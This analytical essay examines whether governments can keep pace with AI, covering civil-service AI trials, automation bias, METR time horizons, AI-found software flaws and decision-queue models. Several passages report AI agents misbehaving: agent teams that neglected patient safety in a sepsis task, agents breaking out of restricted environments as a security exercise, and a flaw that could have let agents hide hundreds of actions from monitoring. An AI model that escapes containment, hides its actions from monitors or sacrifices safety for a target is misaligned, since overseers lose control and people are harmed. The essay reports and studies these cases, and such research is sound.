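- Consult groups the replies to a public consultation by theme. It has supported 38 consultations in 10 departments, and all central departments should get it from 2027, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*.
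- Minute transcribes and summarizes meetings. In tests it cut the time needed to write up a one-hour meeting by an hour, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government*.
- Parlex searches parliamentary debates and questions. Teams in government piloted it in November 2025.
- Redbox was a general chatbot for civil servants. The Incubator retired its code in December 2025.

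The team also built Extract, which turns old planning documents into usable data. It does in under a minute what takes a person one to two hours. Every local authority in England has had access to it since May 2026.

Civil Service World's *Civil service AI tool for consultation analysis passes first public test* reports that the tool, Consult, had an F1 score of 0.76 in a trial with the Scottish government. F1 combines the share of correct themes the tool finds with the share of its reported themes that are correct. If the two shares are equal, a score of 0.76 means the tool misses about a quarter of the correct themes and about a quarter of those it reports are wrong. That accuracy is acceptable when officials check the results, which took them a median of 23 seconds per reply, but it would be poor for sorting emergency calls.

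Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that AI use in the US government is growing faster but remains concentrated in a few large agencies. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) put the Defense Department's share of federal AI contracts at 70% to 90%. One of the department's main systems, Maven, combines satellite images, drone video and other reports to help officers find targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an Army corps using Maven in exercises could match, with about 20 people, the work of a targeting cell of some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. However, an exercise cannot show how many targets officers would misidentify in a real war, and AI was only one of many things that had improved since 2003.

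### Do office assistants save time?

Three British trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, seem to disagree.

| Trial | Staff with licences | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 organizations, late 2024 | 20,000 | None | 26 minutes saved per day |
| Business department, late 2024 | 1,000 | A handful of non-users | Small savings on most tasks, no evidence of higher productivity |
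| Work and pensions department, October 2024 to March 2025 | 3,549 | 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes saved per day |

The first result, from the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), relied on users' own estimates. Computing's *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report* adds that 17% of respondents reported saving no time.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) was more careful about what counted as a saving. It counted time as lost if someone did a task only because they had Copilot, or threw away what it produced. The evaluators also watched six users and five non-users do set tasks, and marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Users made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot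 reveals no clear productivity boost*.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared users with similar staff without a licence, and adjusted for factors such as grade, job and enthusiasm for AI. Its design is the best of the three, but licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and all the savings were self-reported.

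People probably overestimate the time they save. Licence holders at the business department used Copilot for an average of 1.14 actions per working day, so each action would have had to save almost 23 minutes for them to save 26 minutes a day. The true average saving is therefore probably lower, although the most active users may have saved 26 minutes a day.

The results conflict less than they seem to. Nineteen minutes is about 4% of a working day, and a comparison of six people with five could easily miss an effect of that size. In an office that is almost overloaded, like the one in the earlier queueing example, a 4% gain can still cut the average delay by two-thirds. The same gain hardly speeds up the government's decisions if it goes to staff who are not the bottleneck.

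All three trials used models from 2024, which were much weaker than today's. There is little more recent evidence. Japan's Digital Agency surveyed officials in 2026 and estimated that its AI system saved each user 1.83 hours a week, according to AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026). But almost a third of respondents rarely or never used it.

Evaluation is also too slow. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) evaluates a trial that ended in March 2025. It came out in September 2026, after the Incubator had retired Redbox and the government had replaced the department that ran the trial.

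### If analysis becomes 20 times faster

Suppose a decision takes ten days, and analysis accounts for seven of them. If AI makes the analysis 20 times faster, the decision takes

7/20 + 3 = 3.35 days,

which is three times as fast. Making the analysis 200 times faster would save only another third of a day. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law: the part that does not speed up soon takes most of the time.

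AI could also shorten some of the other three days. The times below are guesses.

| Step | Days before | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 7 | 0.35 |
| Comments from other departments | 1 | 0.5 |
| Legal check and drafting the order | 1 | 0.25 |
| Waiting for ministers to meet | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 2.1 |

The decision is now almost five times as fast, and nearly half of the remaining time is spent waiting for ministers to meet. Better software cannot remove that wait. Delegating the decision to an official who can make it without a meeting would cut the total to 1.1 days, nine times as fast as the original process.

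Some of the delay is worth keeping. Kennedy's advisers changed their minds about an air strike during their week of secrecy in 1962. Fast analysis could make such a week more productive, since ministers could ask for a new option in the morning and discuss it that afternoon.

The calculation also assumes that the number of decisions stays the same. When papers become easier to write, departments may write more of them, as some Copilot users did. If a committee can settle 12 papers a week, the mean time to a decision is half a week when it receives 10 papers a week and two weeks when it receives 11.5. That increase of ten and a half days is longer than the time AI saved on the analysis.

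Drafting an order faster does not speed up carrying it out. AI can draft an evacuation order in a minute, but the buses will take as long as before to move people out.

### Advice that nobody checks

Officials in a hurry may accept AI advice without examining it. The business department found that Copilot users checked its output inconsistently, although some had noticed it inventing facts.

An experiment with radiologists suggests that wrong advice from an AI system can seriously mislead even experienced professionals. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell to about 45% when it was wrong. The radiologists were trained for this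 work, though the test could not harm a patient. A minister reading a summary on an unfamiliar subject has less chance of spotting a mistake.

A related danger is that many departments will make the same mistake. Suppose five departments each have a 10% chance of overlooking a warning. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five overlook it is 1 in 100,000. If they all rely on one model, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10.

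Buying AI models from several companies only partly protects against errors, because different models can make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For an important judgement, at least one team should therefore work from the original evidence without AI.

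### Relying on companies the government oversees

A government that depends on a company's model will find it harder to restrict that model. When the US government forced Anthropic to take down Fable 5 in June 2026, the model was unavailable for 18 days. Any agency that relied on it for daily work would have had a strong reason to argue against the order.

Vaintrob warns that AI suppliers could use their position to gain special advantages, evade oversight or influence policy. The risk is greatest where officials lack the expertise to compare products or run a system themselves. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes a modest example of how to reduce this risk. Britain's business department spent two years adapting the Incubator's Redbox code, and kept its own version when the Incubator dropped Redbox. This protects the department if one piece of software disappears,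 but its tool still needs a language model, and few governments could build a good one.

### Teams of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can use tools and carry out a series of steps by itself. Some tasks are too large for one agent, so developers combine agents into teams, which can be less careful than one agent working alone.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers deliberately made it impossible to meet both targets. Treating 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients already costs an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and money.

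In some runs one agent did the job alone, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, a drop of 59 percentage points. The drop was about 35 points for two other recent models and small for two weaker ones. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent, at 3 points. A department therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent or from a team's record on a different task.

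Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but less of it in the news task. The admirals who kept quiet about the Dardanelles in 1915 behaved similarly.

The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work, and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. This brought the teams close to the level of a single agent in almost every case. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The coder responsible for safety has a role similar to that of the safety officer in the Incident Command System.

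Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and only on tasks with a built-in conflict between goals. But emergencies are full of such conflicts, so a government should assume that its own teams of agents need a safety lead until tests show otherwise.

### How fast should governments adopt AI?

Vaintrob argues that governments should adopt AI quickly because they will need it to keep up with problems that AI creates and to oversee companies that already use it heavily. Vaintrob adds that slow adoption now makes rushed adoption more likely later, when a crisis leaves no time for testing and suppliers have more bargaining power.

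The last argument is the most persuasive, because governments in a hurry do drop their checks, as Britain did in 2020. Vaintrob also suggests preparing teams of AI experts outside government who could join it in an emergency. A reader of *The AI Adoption Gap* objected on the forum LessWrong that officials would still need approvals, contracts and training before they could use anything prepared outside. That is a good reason to complete those steps beforehand. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the paper had too little on the dangers of government dependence on AI. Vaintrob discusses them, but early adoption also creates some of that dependence.

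A government can adopt AI quickly for routine work and still keep people in charge of reserved decisions, which are those that are hard to reverse, have wide effects or must be made by someone with legitimate authority. If few decisions are reserved, leaving them to ministers adds little delay. A more accurate model would not change who has the right to order a lockdown, because voters cannot remove a model as they can a minister.

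A minister who signs whatever the AI recommends has only formal authority. Keeping a human in charge means giving that person enough time, independent advice and staff to say no. The US Agriculture Department may already lack the staff. For emergencies that move too fast for a person to respond, ministers can authorize a narrow automatic response in advance, such as disconnecting infected machines when malware is spreading through a hospital network.

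Governments also cannot plan on AI alone, because some problems may arrive before there is advanced AI that they can trust.

### Handing over a task and taking it back

A department could proceed like this:

1. Record for two weeks where decisions wait. Automating a step that is not the bottleneck may only lengthen the next queue.
2. Choose a narrow task whose results people can check and reverse. Dennen and Chernbumroong recommend a tight scope too, and their department has moved from a general chatbot to specific tools, such as one that checks papers before they go to ministers.
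3. Run the AI on past cases, then on live cases alongside staff who cannot see its answers. If it makes no serious error in *n* independent cases, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. With 300 clean cases that is 1%, which could still mean ten serious errors a week in a system handling 1,000 payments.
4. Assign licences or cases at random, and measure finished work instead of asking people how much time they saved. Publish the first results within weeks, before the model is out of date.
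5. Write down the limits, as in a statement of intent: what the AI may do, how much it may spend and what it must refer to a person. Name the official who answers for the results. If several agents work together, give one of them responsibility for safety.
6. Plant mistakes to test the people who check the output. If they catch 12 of 20, and the AI makes 5 mistakes in every 100 cases, about 2 in 100 will get through.
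7. Agree in advance what would stop the system, such as an error rate above 2% or a change of model by the supplier. Any official on duty should be able to stop it, and only a new test should restart it.

A department can stop using an AI system only if its staff can still do the work. It should keep its old forms and contact lists, and have staff do the task without AI one day a month. If the backlog after that day takes more than a week to clear, the department has too few trained people to switch the system off safely.

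## How many decisions fast AI progress would demand

AI could help a government decide faster, but it could also give the government many more decisions to make. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that the increase could be enormous, because AI may compress a century of technological change into a few years.

### A century of technology in a decade

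Their argument has four steps:

1. AI becomes able to do almost all the thinking that human researchers do.
2. Research effort then grows so fast that about a century of technological progress arrives in a decade or less.
3. The new technologies force hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.
4. Some of those decisions cannot wait until advanced AI is available to help with them.

The first two steps rest on growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that running a model of a given ability becomes ten times more efficient each year, and that the computing power for running models grows 2.5-fold. Together, these would raise the effective number of AI researchers 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%, or 600 times the human growth rate. This gap hardly matters while AI does little of the research, but once AI does as much as people do,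 total effort grows almost as fast as AI's contribution. In March 2025, they thought AI would probably reach that point within two decades and could reach it within a few years.

Doubling research effort less than doubles progress, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and often duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year, or almost ten-million-fold over the decade.

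That margin is less safe than it looks, because some experiments cannot be sped up. If these take up a fifth of a field's research time, AI can make the field progress at most five times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that average progress does not depend on the slowest fields, and that AI could choose better experiments or replace some with simulations. This is convincing for mathematics and software, but less so for drugs and power stations. If they are right about the average, the first decisions will probably concern things that people can copy and run on a computer.

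For the third step, they list developments governments would have to respond to, including new biological weapons, drone armies loyal to one leader, claims to resources in space and AI systems that might deserve legal rights. They do not estimate how many decisions these would require.

The fourth step is a reply to people who would leave everything except AI safety to future AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. If AI will soon be far better at discovering drugs, for example, expanding the search by hand today achieves little. But somebody could use a moderately advanced AI to seize power before a better one exists to prevent it. Negotiating treaties and training officials also takes years. And some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it, but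 the winner would have no reason to agree afterwards. This step is the most secure of the four, because it holds even if progress is much slower than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

### The Cuban missile crisis in a day

To show what such a pace would feel like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century happening ten times as fast. At twelve times the speed, a century of events would take a little over eight years.

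| Event | Actual length | At 10 times the speed | At 12 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 6 years | 7 months | 6 months |
| Manhattan Project | 3 years | 3.6 months | 3 months |
| Cuban missile crisis | 13 days | 31 hours | 26 hours |
| Kennedy's secret deliberations | 6 days | 14 hours | 12 hours |

Robert Kennedy later wrote that if the Executive Committee had had only 24 hours, its course "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks".

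Technological progress ten times as fast would cause trouble because people would still think and talk at their usual speed. If Kennedy and Khrushchev had sped up tenfold too, nothing would have changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the past century at its actual pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A cabinet that met weekly would in effect be meeting every ten weeks.

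The comparison conveys the pressure well, but it is not a forecast. Much of the pace of the Cuban Missile Crisis depended on how fast ships could sail, which faster research would not have changed. The Manhattan Project had to build huge factories as well as design a bomb. A government could therefore face ten times as many new designs without every crisis becoming a tenth as long.

### How fast AI is improving

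The most widely quoted measure of how fast AI is progressing comes from METR. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, or estimate how long people would need. They then have a model attempt the same tasks and, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, fit a curve to predict its chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the length of task at which that chance is 50%. A horizon of 27 hours refers to the time people would need, and the model may finish much sooner.

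Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Over *t* months, a doubling time of 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by

2^(*t*/3.6).

A 120-day review, like the one the Super Intelligence Force has begun, lasts 3.9 months, so the horizon slightly more than doubles before the review ends. If models can do 27-hour tasks when the review starts, they can do 58-hour tasks by the time the reviewers report. The earlier doubling times below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

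| Trend | Doubling time | Growth over 120 days | Growth over 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 1.5-fold | 7-fold |
| Since 2023, measured in January 2026 | 131 days | 1.9-fold | 18-fold |
| Since 2024, measured in January 2026 | 89 days | 2.5-fold | 71-fold |
| November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 2.1-fold | 32-fold |

Which trend is right matters little for a four-month review but a great deal for a law that takes 18 months to pass.

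The horizons are uncertain. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the human times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Increases by the same multiple also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

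Forecasters have struggled to predict from the trend even a few months ahead. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March a new model scored about 12 hours, and Cotra called the software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November figure was 27 hours, close to the original prediction, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

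AI is improving less clearly at work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Software flaws outrun the people who fix them

In 2026, AI sped up one step in computer security, finding software flaws, while people still did much of the rest. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws by 13 November. A second count, which used the same method for both years, reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of this to people searching for flaws with AI.

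Anthropic, through Project Glasswing, gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to look for software flaws. It also reports flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of whom are volunteers, and keeps a public ledger of what happens to those reports. The September figures below come from Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

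| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the model | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |

The maintainers' queue more than doubled in about two months, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. Even more possible flaws are still waiting for outside review before they reach the maintainers. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), which leaves more than 31,000 unchecked by outsiders. Some maintainers have been more skeptical than the reviewers; those of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

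The ledger makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and patch in their own products. By the end of November, 629 of 5,087 open-source flaws (12%) had confirmed patches, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The ledger's figure of 217 would make that 4%. On either count, most of the reported flaws still had no confirmed patch.

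Anthropic has responded by giving maintainers less time to fix flaws before it publishes them. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The case for this is that attackers with similar models may find the same flaw while it stays secret. But shortening the deadline does not increase the number of maintainers. Suppose a volunteer can fix two flaws a week and receives 30 serious reports at once. She would fix about 26 in 90 days but only about nine in 30, so Anthropic would publish about 21 unfixed flaws instead of four.

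VulnCheck says attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, and that this share has stayed stable. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported in July that AI was helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, therefore warns against measuring danger by the number of flaws.

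At a constant 1.4%, however, the number of exploited flaws still doubles, from about 670 of 48,150 to about 1,370 of 97,664. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that Google's researchers also found that exploitation had grown by almost 100%. Defenders cannot know in advance which flaws will be exploited, so they have to sort through all of them.

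Hurrying also creates work. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up* (2026) that no evidence linked them, but the director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

This flood of software flaws may not last. AI is partly working through mistakes that programmers made over decades, and discoveries should slow as fewer remain, unless new software adds flaws as quickly. Most of the work also falls on companies and volunteers. A minister might have to decide whether to order every hospital to install a patch immediately, but not what to do about each of 100,000 flaws.

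### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

MacAskill and Moorhouse's faster scenarios depend on AI improving AI, and the AI companies' own evidence on this is conflicting. METR studied one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the change. But METR had no decisive evidence about the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning.

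Google DeepMind reported the opposite in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements could be true if research is getting harder, because AI's help could then be keeping progress steady instead of speeding it up. The difference could also reflect a real change over a few weeks, or just looser language in an interview.

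Epoch AI, a research group, found an acceleration across the industry, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's tests with the length of real tasks that AI completes inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from real tasks that nobody could have completed as set, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. Even so, a gap that large is good reason not to treat METR's hours as a measure of the ordinary work AI can do.

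Many forecasters expect AI to take decades to surpass top professionals across occupations. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 2047. In a November debate, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, but also put the chance of an explosion in AI progress before 2029 at about 20%. A government that accepts Erdil's odds should still prepare now if preparing costs less than a fifth of the loss it would avert in such an explosion.

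### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Each stage can only go so fast, so they expect AI's effects on the economy to unfold over decades even if the methods improve quickly. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. Hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill people have good reasons to adopt AI even more slowly.

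If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments will have more time than MacAskill and Moorhouse fear, since a technology that few people use requires few rules. Their argument is strong for medicine, transport and most office work. It is weaker for threats, because the number of decisions these demand depends on the fastest users rather than the average ones. A criminal can use a new hacking tool without the approvals a hospital would need. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defenders get the same tools, and the share of flaws that are exploited has stayed stable, which gives them some support. But defenders have to install patches through the slow organizations that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

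### From capabilities to decisions

A longer time horizon does not itself put anything on a minister's desk. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability does not even have a true scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. The number of decisions also depends on what people do with the technology:

decisions per year = new developments × share that come into use × government decisions that each one needs.

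The figures below are invented, but they show how much the last two terms matter.

| Case | Developments | Share used | Decisions each | Decisions per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20 | 50% | 2 | 20 |
| Tenfold invention, same adoption | 200 | 50% | 2 | 200 |
| Tenfold invention, slow adoption | 200 | 10% | 2 | 40 |
| The same, with one rule covering four developments | 200 | 10% | 0.25 | 5 |

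If invention increases tenfold, the number of decisions a government faces could thus grow tenfold, double or even fall. It could also grow more than tenfold, because technologies interact, and the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of technologies, just as it does with staff. If cheap drones and engineered viruses arrive in the same year, a government has to consider them together as well as separately.

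Few actual counts of these decisions exist. Between 12 June and 3 December 2026, the US executive branch made at least six major public decisions about AI. It forced Anthropic to take down two models, agreed terms for restoring access, issued an executive order alongside the industry accord, created two task forces and published guidance for prosecutors. Two of these decisions came in the first half of that period and four in the second, while METR's trend implies that the time horizon roughly tripled over the whole period. Six decisions are far too few to establish a growth rate, and the list leaves out secret and routine decisions.

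A government could get much better figures with little effort. Each department could record every AI-related question it is asked to settle, when it arrived, who settled it and whether the answer could be reversed. After six months, officials would know whether their own load was doubling, which they cannot learn from METR's chart.

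## Whether expanded capacity could keep pace with AI

Delegation, playbooks and AI tools each affect a different part of a government's workload, so their effects multiply. The scenario below combines all three, using numbers that are illustrative and not a forecast.

A group of senior ministers can make 20 decisions a week and faces 15. Utilization is 75%, and by the formula for a simple queue a decision takes a fifth of a week on average, or one working day. AI then raises the load tenfold, to 150 a week, and the government responds in three ways:

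- Officials take over 80% of the decisions, which leaves 30.
- Playbooks settle a third of those, which leaves 20.
- AI support doubles the ministers' capacity to 40.

Utilization falls to 50%, and the mean time falls to a twentieth of a week, or about two working hours. The ministers now answer faster than they did before the load rose.

If officials can take only half of the decisions, 75 remain. Playbooks reduce these to 50, which is 125% of capacity, so the queue grows by ten a week.

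### Which assumption matters most

In general,

utilization = load × (1 − share delegated) × (1 − share settled by playbooks) / capacity.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Decisions left per week | Capacity | Utilization | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40 | 50% | 0.05 week |
| Playbooks settle nothing | 30 | 40 | 75% | 0.1 week |
| AI adds nothing | 20 | 20 | 100% | Keeps growing |
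| Officials take 70% | 30 | 40 | 75% | 0.1 week |
| Officials take 60% | 40 | 40 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| Officials take nothing | 100 | 40 | 250% | Keeps growing |

The assumption about delegation matters most and is also the most open to doubt, because fast AI progress could produce many hard-to-reverse decisions that should stay with ministers. A government that could delegate 80% of its decisions in a flood might be able to delegate only half in the emergency that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

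The scenario also assumes that no delegated decisions return to the ministers. Officials make 120 decisions a week, so if one in six comes back on appeal or because it was wrong, the ministers receive another 20 and reach 100% utilization.

AI may not double the number of decisions the ministers can make. If they work 40 hours a week, they have two hours for each decision, and AI would have to save one of those hours. That is plausible if they spend most of the time reading, but not if they spend it arguing with one another. Faster analysis by their staff would shorten the wait for papers but would not give the ministers any more hours.

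### If the load arrives before the delegates are trained

Suppose the load jumps at once to 150 decisions a week and the officials need six months of training. Playbooks and AI are already in place, so 100 decisions a week reach ministers, who can settle 40. After 26 weeks, 1,560 decisions are outstanding.

Twelve trained officials then start work, each able to settle 15 decisions a week. They take 80% of both the backlog and new decisions. The ministers clear their share of the backlog in about 16 weeks, and the officials clear theirs in about 21. The government is therefore behind for almost a year, and by then events will have settled many of the questions.

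The government could put the officials to work untrained. If a third of their decisions came back to the ministers, the ministers would face 60 a week, which is still too many but better than 100, but the officials' bad decisions would harm the people they affected.

A gradual rise is easier to handle. With playbooks and AI but no delegates, the ministers can cope until the load reaches 60 decisions a week, four times its starting level. If the load doubles every year, that takes two years, which is long enough to train people after the rise has begun. If it doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon has been doing, the ministers would have about seven months. Past governments have usually needed between seven months and nearly two years to make a large new staff work well, so training would have to start before the rise did. Nobody knows whether the number of decisions would grow nearly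 as fast as the time horizon.

### Steps that are hard to speed up

Some decisions also have to pass through people or processes outside the government's control.

| Step | What sets the pace | What a government can do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Legislators need time to read, bargain and vote | Draft the bill |
| Courts | Both sides need time to prepare, and the loser may appeal | Write clear powers, reserve judges for urgent cases |
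| Elections | The calendar | Very little |
| Treaties | Every government has to agree | Prepare the text and ways to verify compliance |
| Physical trials | Effects take time to appear | Approve a design, keep a network of test sites |
| Public consent | People need to hear the case and believe it | Consult before the emergency |

Legislatures can pass laws very quickly. The UK government introduced the Coronavirus Bill, which ran to more than 300 pages, on 19 March 2020, and it became law on 25 March. Officials had adapted it from a bill already drafted for an influenza pandemic. But Parliament could move that quickly because almost everyone agreed there was an emergency, and members had little chance to examine what they were passing.

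Parliament also could not do this every week. If one in ten of the 20 decisions left for ministers each week in the scenario needed a new law, the government would need about 100 acts a year, and Parliament normally passes a few dozen. Ministers could instead ask for broad powers and use them many times. That saves Parliament's time but reduces its control, as happened when ministers imposed lockdowns under a 1984 law.

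Governments can agree on a treaty quickly when it requires little of them. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, experts from many governments took four weeks that summer to negotiate a convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents. Governments adopted it on 26 September, and it came into force a month later. The negotiators could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. The convention required governments to give prompt notification of accidents but not to close any reactors, and an agreement to limit AI development would require much more of them.

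RECOVERY, the British trial that showed that dexamethasone saves lives, was fast for a physical trial. It enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after its organizers drafted the plan, and announced the dexamethasone result on 16 June. Better computers could have shortened the paperwork and perhaps the analysis, but not the follow-up, because the trial measured deaths within 28 days. It also needed thousands of patients and could recruit them only as fast as people fell ill.

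Slow experiments delay the problems a government must deal with as well as its response to them. If a new drug or weapon needs two years of physical testing, the government has two years' notice of it, provided somebody is watching. Legal and political delays give no such notice, because a developer does not have to wait for Parliament before training a model. The government is therefore most exposed to technologies that people can copy and run immediately but that only a law or treaty can restrain.

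A government can sometimes act provisionally before slower steps are complete. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take down two models without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. A temporary order like this allows time for those steps, but it also lets officials act before anybody has consented.

### Could AI-assisted government keep up?

The hopeful view is that AI adds to a government's capacity as fast as it adds to the workload. In the scenario, AI helps only the ministers. AI would change the result far more if it could replace the delegates, because a department can copy a tested system in a day instead of training people for six months.

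OpenAI's work in September 2026 gives this view some support. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. People working without the agents would probably have taken longer.

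However, this task suits AI because an escape either works or doesn't, whereas there is no such test for deciding who should have access to a dangerous model. The same report also warns about relying on the results. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

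AI delegates are more promising for the 120 decisions that officials would take than for the 30 that ministers would keep, because the officials' decisions are easier to check and reverse.

The best evidence that expanded capacity could keep pace with AI would come from ordinary government work. If the number of decisions a department made doubled over a year while its staff, waiting times and rate of reversals stayed about the same, AI would be a likely explanation. No government has published such a record.

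### The case for preparing first

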